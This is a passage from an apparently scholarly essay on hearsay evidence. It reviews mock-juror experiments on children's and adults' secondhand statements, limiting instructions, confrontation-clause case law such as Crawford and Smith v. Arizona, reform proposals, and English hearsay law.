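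Sevier's conclusion that the question may be untestable seems too pessimistic. Researchers could film staged incidents, some with a theft and some without. People who watched the films could describe what they saw to others, who would pass it on to mock jurors. Because the researchers would know how often each kind of report was true, they could calculate its likelihood ratio and compare that ratio with the weight the mock jurors gave the report. In 2012, Sevier thought that such a comparison was possible in theory, but that it would be difficult to calculate the probability of guilt before jurors heard the evidence. In a staged experiment, researchers could set that probability by telling participants that, for instance, half the films contain a theft. It would be harder to apply the results to real trials, since volunteers who describe a film have little reason to lie, and nobody knows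 how often real declarants do.

Jurors should give a worthless statement no weight. If the manager of the music store could not have seen who took the CDs, people who hear his accusation should rate the defendant no more likely to be guilty than people who hear no accusation. Testing this requires a group that hears only the other evidence, and Sevier's experiment had no such group. When both the manager and the bystander had flaws, participants still rated the likelihood of guilt at 3.13 out of 7. Sevier thinks this remaining suspicion probably came from the rest of the prosecution's case, but some of it may have come from the accusation.

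## Children's statements and instructions to limit hearsay

In most of the experiments so far, an adult saw a theft or a robbery, someone else repeated his account, and mock jurors gave the repeated account less weight than live testimony. In child abuse trials, where an adult often repeats what a child told her, several studies found no such discount. Jurors face a harder task when a judge lets them hear a statement but tells them to ignore it or use it for only one purpose, because they are then supposed to give it no weight as proof, rather than just less.

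Many US states created special hearsay exceptions in the 1980s and 1990s for children's reports of abuse, partly to spare children from facing the accused in court. Marsil, Montoya and colleagues (2002), in *Child Witness Policy*, point out that the exceptions seldom spare children this, because prosecutors usually call the child as well. John Myers and colleagues studied 42 jury trials in Sacramento and Phoenix. At least one child testified in each, and in all but one, two or more adults also repeated what a child had said. In *Felix v. State*, a girl testified, and then her mother, two psychologists, a pediatrician and a detective repeated her account. The Nevada Supreme Court ruled that so much repetition had unfairly disadvantaged the defendants.

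Most experiments concern the less common situation in which the adult testifies instead of the child.

### When an adult testifies in the child's place

In *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial* (1997), Golding and colleagues had mock jurors read about a man accused of fondling his niece. Depending on the version, the girl testified, her mother or teacher repeated what she had said, or both the girl and the adult testified. In a final version, the prosecution's only witness was a cousin, who said that the girl had spent the night with her at the uncle's house. Jurors convicted equally often whether they heard the girl or the adult, and significantly less often only when they heard the cousin alone. The adult's account therefore made a real difference to the verdict, whereas adding a hearsay witness had barely raised the conviction rate in the experiment by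 Miene and colleagues.

A second experiment added a version in which the girl was four. When the girl testified, about 85% of jurors convicted, whatever her age. When an adult testified in her place, 95% convicted if she was four, 85% if she was six and 76% if she was fourteen. Perhaps jurors saw nothing odd in an adult speaking for a four-year-old but wondered why a teenager wasn't speaking for herself. That would fit Sevier's finding that people distrust hearsay when they can't see an innocent reason for the original speaker's absence.

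Two other studies in which people read about a case had similar results. In *Effects of Suggestive Interviewing and Indirect Evidence on Child Credibility* (1999), Tubb, Wood and Hosch gave 232 mock jurors written materials about a trial for indecency with a child. Verdicts were no different when a police officer testified instead of the child, even if the officer added that he found the child credible. In Golding and colleagues' *The effect of hearsay witness age in a child sexual assault trial* (1999), participants supported the alleged victim as much when a hearsay witness aged 7, 16 or 25 testified as when the child herself did.

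David Ross, Rod Lindsay and Dorothy Marsil found that mock jurors gave hearsay less weight than a child's own testimony in one experiment, but more weight in another. In the first, jurors watched a realistic videotape of a trial and convicted significantly more often when the child testified than when her mother did. In the second, jurors read a summary and convicted more often when a mother, doctor or teacher testified than when the child did. A neighbor's testimony did not have this effect.

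| Study | How jurors learned of the trial | Who testified instead of the child | Convictions, compared with the child testifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golding and colleagues, 1997 | Reading | Mother or teacher | About the same |
| Tubb and colleagues, 1999 | Reading | Police officer | About the same |
| Ross and colleagues, first experiment | Video | Mother | Fewer |
| Ross and colleagues, second experiment | Reading | Mother, doctor or teacher | More |

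Ross and his colleagues attributed the conflict to how credible the adult seemed. In the videotaped trial, the defendant was the child's father, and the mother was divorced from him, so she had an obvious motive to lie. In the written trial, the defendant was a neighbor, and the adults had no evident quarrel with him. If this explanation is right, jurors used the testifying adult's credibility to judge the child's. A pediatrician who honestly repeats a false accusation would then be more persuasive than the child who made it.

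The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in format as well as in the adult's motive. Readers don't see a frightened child on the stand or hear her voice, so live testimony may lose much of its advantage when presented in writing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a realistic trial in which the adult has no stake in the result.

It also isn't obvious that jurors should discount an adult's report in these cases. Marsil and colleagues describe an experiment by Douglas Peters in which children watched a staged theft. Of those who later looked at photographs, 75% picked out the thief and 8% said he wasn't there. Of those who faced a live lineup with the thief in it, 33% picked him out and 58% said he wasn't there. Kay Bussey and colleagues found that children of three and five were less willing to report that a man had broken a glass if he was in the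 room, while nine-year-olds reported it either way. A young child may therefore say less in front of the accused than she told her mother at home, and the jury may lose less by hearing only from the mother than it would by not hearing from an adult eyewitness. But the children in these experiments had something true to report, so the results don't show whether facing the accused also deters false accusations, which is one of the usual arguments for making accusers appear.

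### True and false accusations in staged trials

*Children's Out-of-Court Statements* (Goodman and Myers, 2006) describes a study in which the researchers knew which accusations were true. Each child had a play session with a man, who touched some of the children on the stomach, nose or neck. The researchers told the other children to say that he had touched them. A real social worker interviewed each child on videotape, and the researchers then staged three trials about each child's accusation. In one the child testified live, in another jurors watched the tape, and in the third the social worker described what the child had said. The 370 jurors came from the community, and the researchers told them to treat the touching as if it were battery.

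Jurors thought children were less likely to be making false statements when they testified live, and these judgments predicted how confident jurors were that the defendant was guilty. Jurors therefore discounted the social worker's account, even though she had no quarrel with him. This suggests that the mother's motive only partly explains why jurors discounted hearsay in the videotaped trial by Ross and colleagues, and that seeing the child also matters.

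Yet jurors had difficulty telling the truthful children from the lying ones in all three kinds of trial. Every child accused the man, so the accusation was equally probable whether or not he had done it (a likelihood ratio of 1). Jurors could do better than chance only by noticing something in how the child or the social worker told the story. Live testimony made both the truthful and the lying children more believable.

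Of the available research, this comes closest to the missing benchmark for how much weight a statement deserves, and the result is unfavorable to live testimony. However, the children told only small lies, and they did so because adults asked them to. A child who falsely accuses a relative of abuse and has to maintain her story for months may be easier to detect. Or she may sincerely believe something an interviewer suggested, in which case jurors who watch for signs of lying will find none.

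In the second study, 170 mock jurors sat on juries that considered real allegations of sexual abuse. Some watched the videotaped interview with the child, and some of those could watch it again while deliberating. Others heard an actor playing a police officer describe the interview. How the interview was presented had no direct effect on verdicts. But jurors who saw the tape were more likely to think that the child had told the interviewer everything. This made them believe the child more, which in turn made them more likely to think the defendant guilty. After deliberation, ratings of the witnesses' credibility no longer differed significantly between the groups. Nobody knew which of the allegations were true, so believing the child more could have made jurors more or less accurate.

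The project also surveyed 248 jurors who had just decided real child abuse cases, which partly answers the objection that mock jurors aren't real jurors. Across all three studies, jurors were somewhat skeptical of the adults' accounts, and this skepticism indirectly affected their views of guilt. The survey is weaker evidence than the staged trials because only 48% of the jurors replied and they weren't randomly assigned to hear a child or an adult.

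### What interviewers forget

In *The accuracy of mothers' memories of conversations with their preschool children* (1999), Maggie Bruck and colleagues criticized courts for presuming, without evidence, that honest adults can remember the words of a child they are quoting. They had mothers talk to their preschool children about a play session from several days earlier, then questioned the mothers three days later. The mothers recalled about 66% of the main events but only about 35% of the details their children had given them. They were especially poor at remembering whether a child had volunteered something or said it in answer to a question, and sometimes whether it was the child or the mother who had said it. Warning them in advance that the study was about memory made no difference.

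Professionals remembered more of what had happened to the child but had similar trouble remembering the conversation itself. Warren and Woodall (1999), in *The reliability of hearsay testimony*, asked 27 experienced interviewers to question preschool children about an event and then immediately recall the interview. On average, they recalled 83% of the main activities and 65% of the details the children had reported. They recalled only about 20% of the specific questions and answers, though what they did recall was highly accurate. Campbell (2002), in *Interviewing Children*, adds that over 80% of their questions were specific or called for a short fixed answer, and 16% were leading, although most of the interviewers believed they had asked mainly open questions.

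Campbell reproduces an interview that shows why this matters. A child had played doctor with a woman named Traci, who had put the child's arms on a scale. When the interviewer asked how Traci had checked the arm, the child said vaguely that she had put something on it. The interviewer asked whether it was paint. The child agreed, said it was black when asked the color, and added that it had come off during the night. The interviewer later reported that the child had told her Traci painted his arm black. A jury would have heard this vivid detail from a small child without learning that the interviewer had suggested the paint.

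Taking notes did not solve the problem. Michael Lamb and colleagues compared recordings of interviews with 20 alleged victims in Israel with the investigators' notes. The law required the investigators to write down everything verbatim, but their notes left out 57% of what they had said, including 53% of their suggestive remarks, and a quarter of the relevant details the children gave. The notes contained almost nothing false, but an investigator who read them out in court would still give the jury the wrong idea of how the child came to make the accusation.

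The usual argument for excluding hearsay is that cross-examination can test the relaying witness but not the declarant. With children's statements, it may not properly test even the relaying witness. If a defense lawyer asks the interviewer whether she suggested answers to the child, she may sincerely say no because she has forgotten that she did.

Invented figures can illustrate how a juror's estimate suffers when the interviewer's questions are unknown. Suppose that 80% of abused children and 5% of other children report abuse when asked an open question, while 90% and 45% do so when asked a leading one. A report after an open question has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and should raise a juror's estimate of guilt from 20% to 80%. After a leading question, the ratio is only 2 and the estimate should be 33%. If half of all interviews are of each type and the interviewer can't say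 which type she conducted, the average reporting rates are 85% and 25%, the ratio is 3.4 and the best estimate is 46%. That is 34 points too low if the question was open and 13 points too high if it was leading. If the report were excluded, the estimate would stay at 20%, which is 60 points too low after an open question and 13 points too low after a leading one, so letting the juror hear the report is still better. A recording of the interview would remove both errors, provided the juror could recognize a leading question and knew how much it mattered.

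### Whether jurors notice suggestive questioning

The most favorable evidence comes from two linked experiments that Maithilee Pathak and William Thompson published in 1999. Children watched a janitor either clean some toys or play with them, and an hour later an interviewer questioned them in a neutral or a suggestive way. Children questioned neutrally reported accurately what the janitor had done, but suggestive questioning led the others to report it wrongly. Next, adults each watched a tape of one interview and retold on video what the child had said. Mock jurors from universities and the community then watched these retellings and judged what the janitor had done and whether the questioning had been suggestive.

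The adults who watched the interviews recognized suggestive questions and thought these had influenced the child. The mock jurors, who saw only the retellings, were better at working out what the janitor had done if the interviewer had questioned the child neutrally.

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this result. Sevier cites it to show that jurors take a child's suggestibility into account, and quotes Pathak and Thompson's judgment that jurors were "appropriately sensitive to the quality of the information elicited from the children". Marsil and colleagues stress that the mock jurors could not tell how much suggestive questions had influenced the child, and think this should greatly concern courts.

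Both readings fit the finding that jurors did worse after suggestive questioning. If the janitor was equally likely to have cleaned or played, jurors who gave a false report no weight would be right about half the time, the same as guessing, while jurors who believed it would be right much less often. Both groups would do worse than jurors who heard an accurate report, so telling the readings apart requires comparing the jurors' answers with guessing. On the favorable reading, the mock jurors correctly gave the inaccurate accounts no weight. They could have done so without knowing that the questions were suggestive, if the retold story was vague or incoherent.

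A later experiment on sexual abuse cases was less reassuring. Its 360 participants considered either the original interview with a child or the interviewer's testimony about it, and the interview was good, typical or poor. Those who read the original interview were more likely to find the defendant guilty if it was good than if it was typical or poor. Among those given the interviewer's testimony, the quality of the interview made no significant difference to verdicts. Only about 30 people considered each of the 12 versions of the case, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But the result is what one would expect if interviewers leave their questions out of their testimony, because jurors can't allow for leading questions they aren't told about.

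The conflict with Pathak and Thompson probably stems more from differences in the evidence jurors heard than from differences in the jurors. Pathak and Thompson's hearsay witnesses only had to watch a tape, had noticed the suggestive questions, and described the interview immediately afterward in answer to set questions. A professional interviewer has to think of the next question while she listens, and has a reputation to protect when she describes how she conducted the interview. Suggestive questioning had also made the children's reports in the janitor study false, so their stories may have sounded odd, whereas an allegation of abuse can sound much the same after a good interview or a bad one. No experiment has varied these features separately, so this is only the most likely explanation.

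Retelling can also make a child's account more persuasive. *The Believability of Children and Their Interviewers' Hearsay Testimony* (Warren, Nunez and colleagues, 2002) compared an actual interview with an interviewer's word-for-word account of it and with an interviewer's summary. College students rated the interviewers as more accurate and truthful than the children. Students who got only the summary rated the interview's quality higher and sometimes found the child's statements, including false ones, more believable. A summary leaves out the hesitations, contradictions and prompts that would have made listeners doubt the child.

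This seems to contradict the finding that jurors believed children more after watching a tape than after hearing a police officer. But a tape should help a child's case if the interview was good and hurt it if the interview was bad, so studies that use different tapes can get different results on average. Lamb and Campbell both recommend recording interviews electronically. The US Supreme Court declined to require this in *Idaho v. Wright* (1990), even though the doctor in that case had asked leading questions and had a preconceived idea of what had happened. Nance's argument that parties should produce the best available evidence is unusually strong here because a recording costs little and spares the child from being questioned again.

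### Statements that jurors may use for one purpose only

Because the same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another, juries often hear statements that they must not treat as true. Suppose a man sues a shop for searching him after a worker accused him of theft, and the manager repeats the accusation to explain the search. If the man's lawyer asks, the judge will tell the jurors not to use the accusation as proof of a theft. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, calls this a limiting instruction and distinguishes it from an instruction to disregard, which a judge gives when jurors have heard something they should not have heard.

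Courts presume that jurors follow instructions about hearsay, but many judges have doubted it. Learned Hand wrote that a limiting instruction requires "a mental gymnastic" that nobody can perform. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), an army doctor was accused of poisoning his wife, who had told a nurse, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me." The government defended the use of her words as evidence of her state of mind. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, writing that the "reverberating clang" of such an accusation "would drown all weaker sounds."

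In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the government tried two men together for robbery. One had confessed and named the other. The judge told the jury that the confession was hearsay against the second man and that they should ignore it when deciding his case. The Supreme Court reversed the second man's conviction because "the practical and human limitations of the jury system cannot be ignored". According to the treatise section *Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions*, this is one of the few cases in which the Court has rejected the presumption that jurors follow instructions.

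Expert testimony poses a subtler version of the problem, because an expert often bases her opinion on what other people told her. Some courts let her repeat this to the jury if the judge tells jurors to use it only to decide how much weight her opinion deserves, not as evidence that it is true. Schuller (1995), in *Expert Evidence and Hearsay*, studied how jurors use such information by having a hundred psychology students each consider one of four versions of a trial in which a woman said she had killed her abusive husband in self-defense. In every version, an expert for the defense testified about battered woman syndrome, a set of psychological effects that some experts attribute to repeated abuse.

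Students thought the events were less likely to have happened when they heard about them only secondhand from the expert than when the trial included independent evidence. So they discounted the hearsay, as mock jurors did in most experiments on adult speakers, but they did not ignore it. It influenced their verdicts mainly by changing their beliefs about whether the events had happened, a use the instruction forbids, rather than by changing their opinion of the expert's testimony.

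It is hard to see how they could have obeyed such an instruction. An expert's opinion that a woman feared for her life is worth little if the beatings it relies on never took place, so a juror weighing the opinion has to consider whether they happened, and the expert's report is part of the evidence on that point. The instruction seems more at fault than the jurors. Sklansky complains more generally that because lawyers assume all such instructions fail, they tolerate some that make no sense.

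Jurors can disobey a limiting instruction without overvaluing the statement. On the earlier figures, the manager's report should raise a juror's estimate of the probability that the man took the watch from 20% to 53%. A juror who obeyed the instruction and treated the report only as an explanation of the search would stay at 20%, which is 33 points too low. A juror who disobeyed but weighed the report sensibly would reach the correct estimate. Disobedience makes estimates less accurate only if jurors also give the statement more than twice its true weight, and Schuller's students gave no sign of doing that. Experiments that compare jurors' use of hearsay with the legal standard of zero therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy rationale, though they matter a great deal to a defendant who was promised that the jury would not use the statement against him.

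The December 2026 change to the federal rule on witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements should make these instructions less common. Judges will no longer have to tell jurors to use an unsworn inconsistent statement only as a reason to doubt the witness.

### Telling jurors to ignore what they have heard

People who think instructions to disregard are useless usually argue that nobody can forget on command and that the attempt draws attention to the evidence. Sklansky adds another reason, popular among scholars. On the story model of jury decisions, jurors fit the evidence into a coherent story and judge each new piece partly by how well it fits. If jurors have heard that the worker saw the man take the watch, they may read his quick exit from the shop as flight, and they may still see it that way even if they later set her words aside.

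Much of the evidence for this pessimism does not concern hearsay. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) still relies on a 1985 study by Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks. They found that mock jurors were more likely to convict when told about a defendant's criminal record, and that the judge's limiting instructions did not appear to correct this. A criminal record may be a special case, because most people think that someone who has stolen before is more likely to have stolen again, and they may see no good reason to set that belief aside.

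Three experiments with college students compared hearsay with evidence of a prior conviction. In the first two, students listened to an enactment of a theft trial in which the defense objected to one of these kinds of prosecution evidence. The judge admitted the evidence, ruled it inadmissible without explanation, or ruled it inadmissible and explained the legal reason. Another group never heard the evidence. Explaining the law backfired when the evidence was a prior conviction, but not when it was hearsay. The witness's credibility did not affect whether students could disregard the evidence. The third experiment suggested that the explanation had different effects because students already held different views about how fair it is to use each kind of evidence to judge guilt.

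This may help explain a conflict in the literature. After reviewing the research, Sklansky concludes that instructions work better when the judge gives jurors a reason to follow them, when they come at the end of the trial, and when jurors deliberate before reaching a verdict. The failed explanation of the rule on prior convictions seems to contradict the first of these conclusions, but jurors do not necessarily accept the law's reason for a rule. A judge who says it is unfair to convict a man on the word of someone who never came to court may be telling jurors what they already suspect, whereas a judge who tells them to disregard a criminal record they think is obviously relevant is asking them to act against their own judgment. *Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions* is more pessimistic and quotes a leading text that says instructions fail to achieve their purpose. For hearsay, Sklansky's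 view seems closer to the truth, though the relevant experiments are few and mostly used students who never deliberated.

In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (1981), Thompson, Geoffrey Fong and David Rosenhan found that inadmissible evidence favoring the defendant made mock jurors less likely to convict, while inadmissible evidence favoring the prosecution had no significant effect. Varying the judge's instructions made no difference. Yet jurors who had heard the evidence for the prosecution thought it had influenced their verdicts, and those who had heard the evidence for the defendant thought it had not. Both groups were apparently wrong, so a judge will learn little by asking jurors whether they can disregard a statement.

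## What the rule is for if jurors cope with hearsay

A defendant can object to hearsay without claiming that the jury will believe it. Raleigh's demand to face Cobham would have been just as reasonable if his jurors had been excellent judges of secondhand evidence.

Some defenders of the fairness rationale appeal to dignity. They argue that anyone who wants the state to punish a man should have to say so in front of him and answer his questions. Others appeal to legitimacy. The law professor Eleanor Swift, whose work Sevier discusses, predicted in 1987 that ordinary people would think it unfair to base verdicts on the statements of absent accusers and might lose respect for the courts. She and Roger Park, another evidence scholar, also worried that without a formal rule, judges would have too much freedom to choose which hearsay a jury hears.

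In 1554, half a century before Raleigh's trial, the Crown tried Sir Nicholas Throckmorton for treason over a rebellion against Mary I. Its main evidence was a deposition in which the Duke of Suffolk repeated what his brother had told him, and neither man appeared at the trial. The jury acquitted Throckmorton, and the Crown fined and imprisoned the jurors. They may have acquitted him because they resented the procedure or because they found the duke's story weak. Sevier concedes that the record doesn't show which.

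Psychologists have better evidence that people care about procedure for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, someone in authority set participants demanding tasks. Some participants could give their opinions of the tasks beforehand, some could do so only afterward, knowing it would change nothing, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand were the most satisfied, but even those who spoke too late were significantly more satisfied than those who never spoke. A defendant might likewise value questioning his accuser even if it did not affect the verdict. But the participants were judging how someone had treated them, and the experiment tested the effect of giving an opinion rather than facing an accuser.

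The dignity argument also supports only part of the current rule. Rule 802 restricts the defendant's hearsay as well as the prosecution's, but a defendant who offers a statement in his own favor does not lose a chance to face an accuser.

### The American right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". For more than two decades, the Supreme Court treated this right largely as a guarantee of reliability. Under *Ohio v. Roberts* (1980), prosecutors who wanted to use an absent person's statement normally had to show that the person was unavailable and that the statement was reliable. A statement that fell under a "firmly rooted" hearsay exception automatically counted as reliable, so the constitutional right depended on the same untested psychological assumptions as the exceptions.

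The Court abandoned this approach in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Michael Crawford had stabbed a man who he said had tried to rape his wife. She did not testify, but prosecutors played a recording of her statement to the police, which undermined his claim of self-defense. The Court reversed his conviction. It held that the Constitution requires testing reliability by cross-examination, and that a judge cannot skip this test because a statement seems trustworthy. Prosecutors may use an absent witness's "testimonial" statement only if the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine her.

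Whether a statement is testimonial depends mainly on its primary purpose. Statements that police gather to prove a past crime usually are testimonial, while a call for help during an emergency is not. The shop worker's remark to her manager probably isn't testimonial, but a signed statement to a detective the next day would be. The right leaves a lot of hearsay to the ordinary rules of evidence, and it does not apply in civil cases.

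Sevier reads *Crawford* as protecting dignity, but the Court also described cross-examination as a way to find out whether a statement is reliable. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), it held that prosecutors could not rely on a laboratory's certificates alone to prove that a powder was cocaine. It explained that the defense might have asked the analysts which tests they ran, how likely those tests were to go wrong, and whether they had the skill to interpret the results. Those questions would make a verdict more accurate. Under *Crawford*, the defendant may also insist on asking them even when a judge expects the answers to change nothing.

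Most of the recent difficulty has involved laboratory evidence. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, an analyst named Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs but left the laboratory before the trial. Another analyst, Greggory Longoni, read her notes, told the jury what they showed and gave his own opinion that the items were illegal drugs. Arizona argued that he had repeated Rast's findings only to explain his opinion. The Court disagreed because her findings supported his opinion only if they were true, so the jury had to decide whether to believe them in order to judge it. Schuller's mock jurors had similarly used secondhand information from an expert to decide what had happened, despite an instruction not to. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Sixth Amendment*, praised the decision as common sense.

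The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether Rast's notes were testimonial, and later cases have not settled what a substitute expert may testify to. The question in *Johns v. Georgia*, according to SCOTUSblog, was whether a substitute witness may recite testimonial statements from an autopsy report that is not itself in evidence. The Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, which sets no precedent. In *Busby v. Mississippi*, the defendant's lawyers, Loss-Eaton and Carney (2026), asked whether a state may present laboratory results through a reviewer who neither performed nor watched the tests. The Court vacated the Mississippi court's judgment and sent the case back.

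In *Pitts v. Mississippi* (2025), a child testified in court from behind a screen. A state law entitled her to one, but the Court unanimously held that the trial judge first had to find that this particular child needed it, as the law firm Wiggin and Dana explains. A screen does not stop a defense lawyer from asking questions, so the right to confrontation evidently includes something besides cross-examination. Making a child face the defendant may even make her testimony less accurate, since the youngest children in Bussey's experiment were less willing to report what a man had done when he was in the room.

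*Crawford* may not last in its present form. In *Franklin v. New York*, Justice Samuel Alito (2025) agreed that the Court should not hear the case but urged it to reconsider *Crawford* in a suitable one. He argued that historical research had cast doubt on the Court's account of the common law, and that the decision had not produced predictable results. In passages reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, he called the case law "unstable and badly in need of repair" and noted that Justice Neil Gorsuch also saw a problem. He acknowledged that the Court might reaffirm *Crawford*.

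### Why people dislike trials that use hearsay

In 2016 Sevier tested whether the public shares the fairness rationale. He recruited 321 people online. Half read about a man on trial for plotting to murder a state senator, and half about a company hearing over a plot to plant drugs in a boss's office. In each story, a coworker confessed and implicated the accused. Participants rated the proceeding from 1 to 7:

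| How the coworker's account was presented | Satisfaction | Fairness | Likely accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written confession | 4.33 | 4.13 | 4.41 |
| Live testimony without cross-examination | 4.73 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Live testimony with cross-examination | 5.15 | 5.16 | 5.35 |

The middle row helps separate a concern for dignity from a concern for information. A witness who appears but answers no questions gives the jury little new information, but he does have to accuse the defendant in person. If people care about dignity, they should value his appearance alone.

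Sevier's figures don't fully support his conclusion that the form of the evidence affected satisfaction through perceived fairness and not through perceived accuracy. From the top row to the bottom, the accuracy rating rose by 0.94 and the fairness rating by 1.03. The regression coefficient in his footnote for the form of the evidence and perceived accuracy is more than three times its standard error, which indicates a clear relationship, although he writes that the regression found none.

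In the middle row, the witness's mere appearance raised the fairness rating by 0.42 and the accuracy rating by only 0.14, which favors the fairness explanation. But if the three groups were about the same size, a fairness increase that large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten.

A second study provides stronger evidence. Each of 164 people read two versions of Raleigh's trial, one with Cobham's written confession and one in which Cobham testified without cross-examination. They found the second version fairer and more satisfying but no more likely to produce an accurate verdict. Some averages for different questions are identical to two decimal places, so the published figures may contain a copying error. When Sevier asked the people who disliked the hearsay version to explain why in their own words, 79% gave reasons that coders classified as concerning fairness to the defendant.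 Forced to choose between fairness and accuracy, 70% chose fairness.

The two motives are hard to separate in people's written answers. The coders looked for words such as "fair" and "rights", and they counted under fairness one answer that objected to letting people make unfounded accusations. Its writer was probably worried that such accusations might be false. Someone who calls a trial unfair may mean that it insulted the defendant, or that it gave an innocent man no way to clear himself.

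Sevier's 2023 replication compared the written confession with live testimony from a nobleman who faced cross-examination. Of 201 people recruited, 122 passed the attention and comprehension checks. In the hearsay group, 90.2% were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 52.5% of those who read the live testimony. Of the dissatisfied people in the hearsay group, 65.5% mainly blamed unfairness. This time hearsay lowered ratings of accuracy too, from 3.80 to 2.59, while ratings of fairness fell from 4.07 to 1.84.

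He estimated that perceived unfairness accounted for 57% of the effect on satisfaction and perceived inaccuracy for 13%. Those percentages are less informative than they look, because people who dislike a trial are likely to call it unfair for that reason. Most of the written complaints were about the lack of cross-examination, which matters under both rationales.

Both treason stories were also extreme. The absent accuser supplied essentially the whole case, and in the history they are based on, he was in a prison cell nearby. People who object to that may not object to a dead woman's remark that supports other evidence.

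### Whether public opinion can justify the rule

Even a strong dislike of hearsay does not show that people want courts to exclude it. All these participants compared hearsay with a trial in which the speaker appeared. None read a version in which the judge excluded the statement and the speaker did not appear, as happens when the speaker has died and the rule bars the statement. People who would rather hear from the shop worker might still prefer her manager's report to nothing. A researcher could test this by asking them to rate a trial that ends in acquittal because the jury never learned that she had accused anyone.

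Public opinion is relevant to Swift's prediction that verdicts based on absent accusers would weaken respect for courts. Sevier cites research in which people viewed the police as more legitimate when officers explained the reason for a stop and let the person respond. But giving a low rating to a trial one has just read about online is much milder than refusing to accept courts' decisions.

Public opinion matters much less to the argument from dignity. If a defendant has a right to face his accuser, he has it even when the public is eager to convict him, and unpopular defendants need it most. Public approval would not have made Raleigh's treatment fair. People can also sincerely dislike a practice that wrongs nobody. The surveys therefore give legislators a reason to be careful about dropping the rule, but they do not show that anyone has a right to it.

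### What the main reform proposals would admit

Judge Richard Posner, who criticized the excited utterance exception in *Boyce*, would replace most of the categories with one test. A judge would admit hearsay if it is reliable, if the jury can understand its strengths and limitations, and if it would materially improve the chance of a correct verdict. The reliability requirement seems stricter than necessary, because hearing a weak statement does little harm if jurors understand how weak it is.

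The usual objection to such a test is that it gives judges too much discretion. Sevier illustrates the danger with *United States v. Bowman* (2002), in which a trial judge let jurors see a motorcycle club's constitution, including a clause limiting membership to white men. The appeals court ruled that this was an abuse of discretion but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong enough. But fixed categories have not made rulings dependable. In a 2021 examination of case law that Sevier cites, Jeffrey Bellin and Diana Bibb noted how often hearsay errors appear.

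Swift's own proposal would require the party offering hearsay to produce background facts about the speaker and the circumstances in which she saw the event, remembered it and spoke. In the shop case, the prosecutor would need a witness who could say where the worker was standing and whether she had a grudge. This fits the experiments better than the other proposals do, because Sevier's mock jurors allowed for a speaker's flaws when they learned of them, and the main difficulty with hearsay is that jurors may not be told about those flaws. But the prosecutor would choose the background witness and could choose one who had never noticed the display case, so the defense would still have to investigate.

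Ronald Allen has argued that the hearsay rule should be abolished because its exceptions have already turned it into a rule of admission. Judges could still exclude a statement under Rule 403 if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. Swift worried that Rule 403 would then become the hearsay rule in practice, so abolition might bring back the discretion that critics of Posner's test object to.

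Sevier would exclude only accusatory hearsay, which he defines as an out-of-court statement that intentionally implicates a party in wrongdoing, whether or not the speaker expected a court to hear it. Courts would presumptively admit all other hearsay. His rule would apply in civil as well as criminal cases and would replace the present exceptions and exemptions.

He tried out the idea in a pilot study of a murder trial, with 124 people left after checks. Participants rated the trial's fairness and legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.66 when the defendant's brother-in-law testified that he had seen the killing, 3.38 when a detective repeated what the brother-in-law had told the police, and 3.44 when a friend repeated what the brother-in-law had said in confidence. Only the statement to the police is testimonial, so the constitutional right distinguishes it from the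 statement to the friend, but participants apparently did not. With roughly 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of more than half a point.

In the fourth version, which represented non-accusatory hearsay, a phone company employee presented a report placing the defendant's phone near the scene, and the rating was 5.09. This is a poor comparison, because a phone record differs from a human accusation in much more than whether it accuses anyone. For instance, the brother-in-law might have had a motive to lie, since the defense suggested that he was the killer, and that concern doesn't apply to a phone record. A better comparison would be a harmless secondhand remark by a person, such as what time the mall had opened.

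The definition also needs work. Read literally, it would exclude the defendant's own confession to a friend because it implicates him in wrongdoing, although he doesn't need to confront himself. It would also exclude many emergency calls by victims of domestic violence. Sevier suggests an exception for these calls on the theory that the defendant caused the victim's absence from court, but in many of these cases the jury has to decide whether he attacked her.

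The table applies each proposal, the present federal rules and English criminal law to the manager's report of the worker's accusation.

| Rule | The worker could testify | The worker has died |
|---|---|---|
| Present federal rules | Exclude, unless an exception applies | Exclude, unless an exception applies |
| Posner | Admit if it passes his test | Admit if it passes his test |
| Swift | Admit with background facts | Admit with background facts |
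| Abolition | Admit, subject to Rule 403 | Admit, subject to Rule 403 |
| Sevier | Exclude | Exclude, unless courts add an exception |
| England, criminal cases | Usually exclude | Usually admit |

### England and the European Court of Human Rights

England has tried two of these approaches. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 abolished the ban in civil cases. A party who plans to use hearsay should warn the other side, which can ask the court's permission to call the speaker and cross-examine her. The judge then decides how much weight to give the statement, considering, for example, whether the party could reasonably have produced the speaker, how soon after the event she spoke, whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent the facts, and whether the statement is multiple hearsay. This scheme resembles the Irish proposal of 1988. We can learn little about jurors from it, because judges decide nearly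 all English civil cases alone.

The Criminal Justice Act 2003 applies to jury trials and keeps a general ban with much broader exceptions. The prosecution or the defense can use a statement by an identified person who has died, is too ill to testify, is abroad and cannot reasonably be brought to court, or has disappeared. With the judge's permission, they can also use a statement by a witness too frightened to testify. A judge can also admit any hearsay in the interests of justice, though courts are reluctant to do this when the speaker could testify. The Act also lets juries treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as proof of what it says, a change that the US federal rules made only in December 2026.

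To reduce the risk of a bad verdict, a judge can exclude hearsay that would make the trial unfair, and must stop a case that depends on hearsay so unconvincing that a conviction would be unsafe. If the dying shop worker had given a detective a signed statement, an English jury would probably hear it. Under *Crawford*, an American jury could hear it only if the defendant had been able to question her or if an old exception for dying declarations survives. The Court has not settled whether it does.

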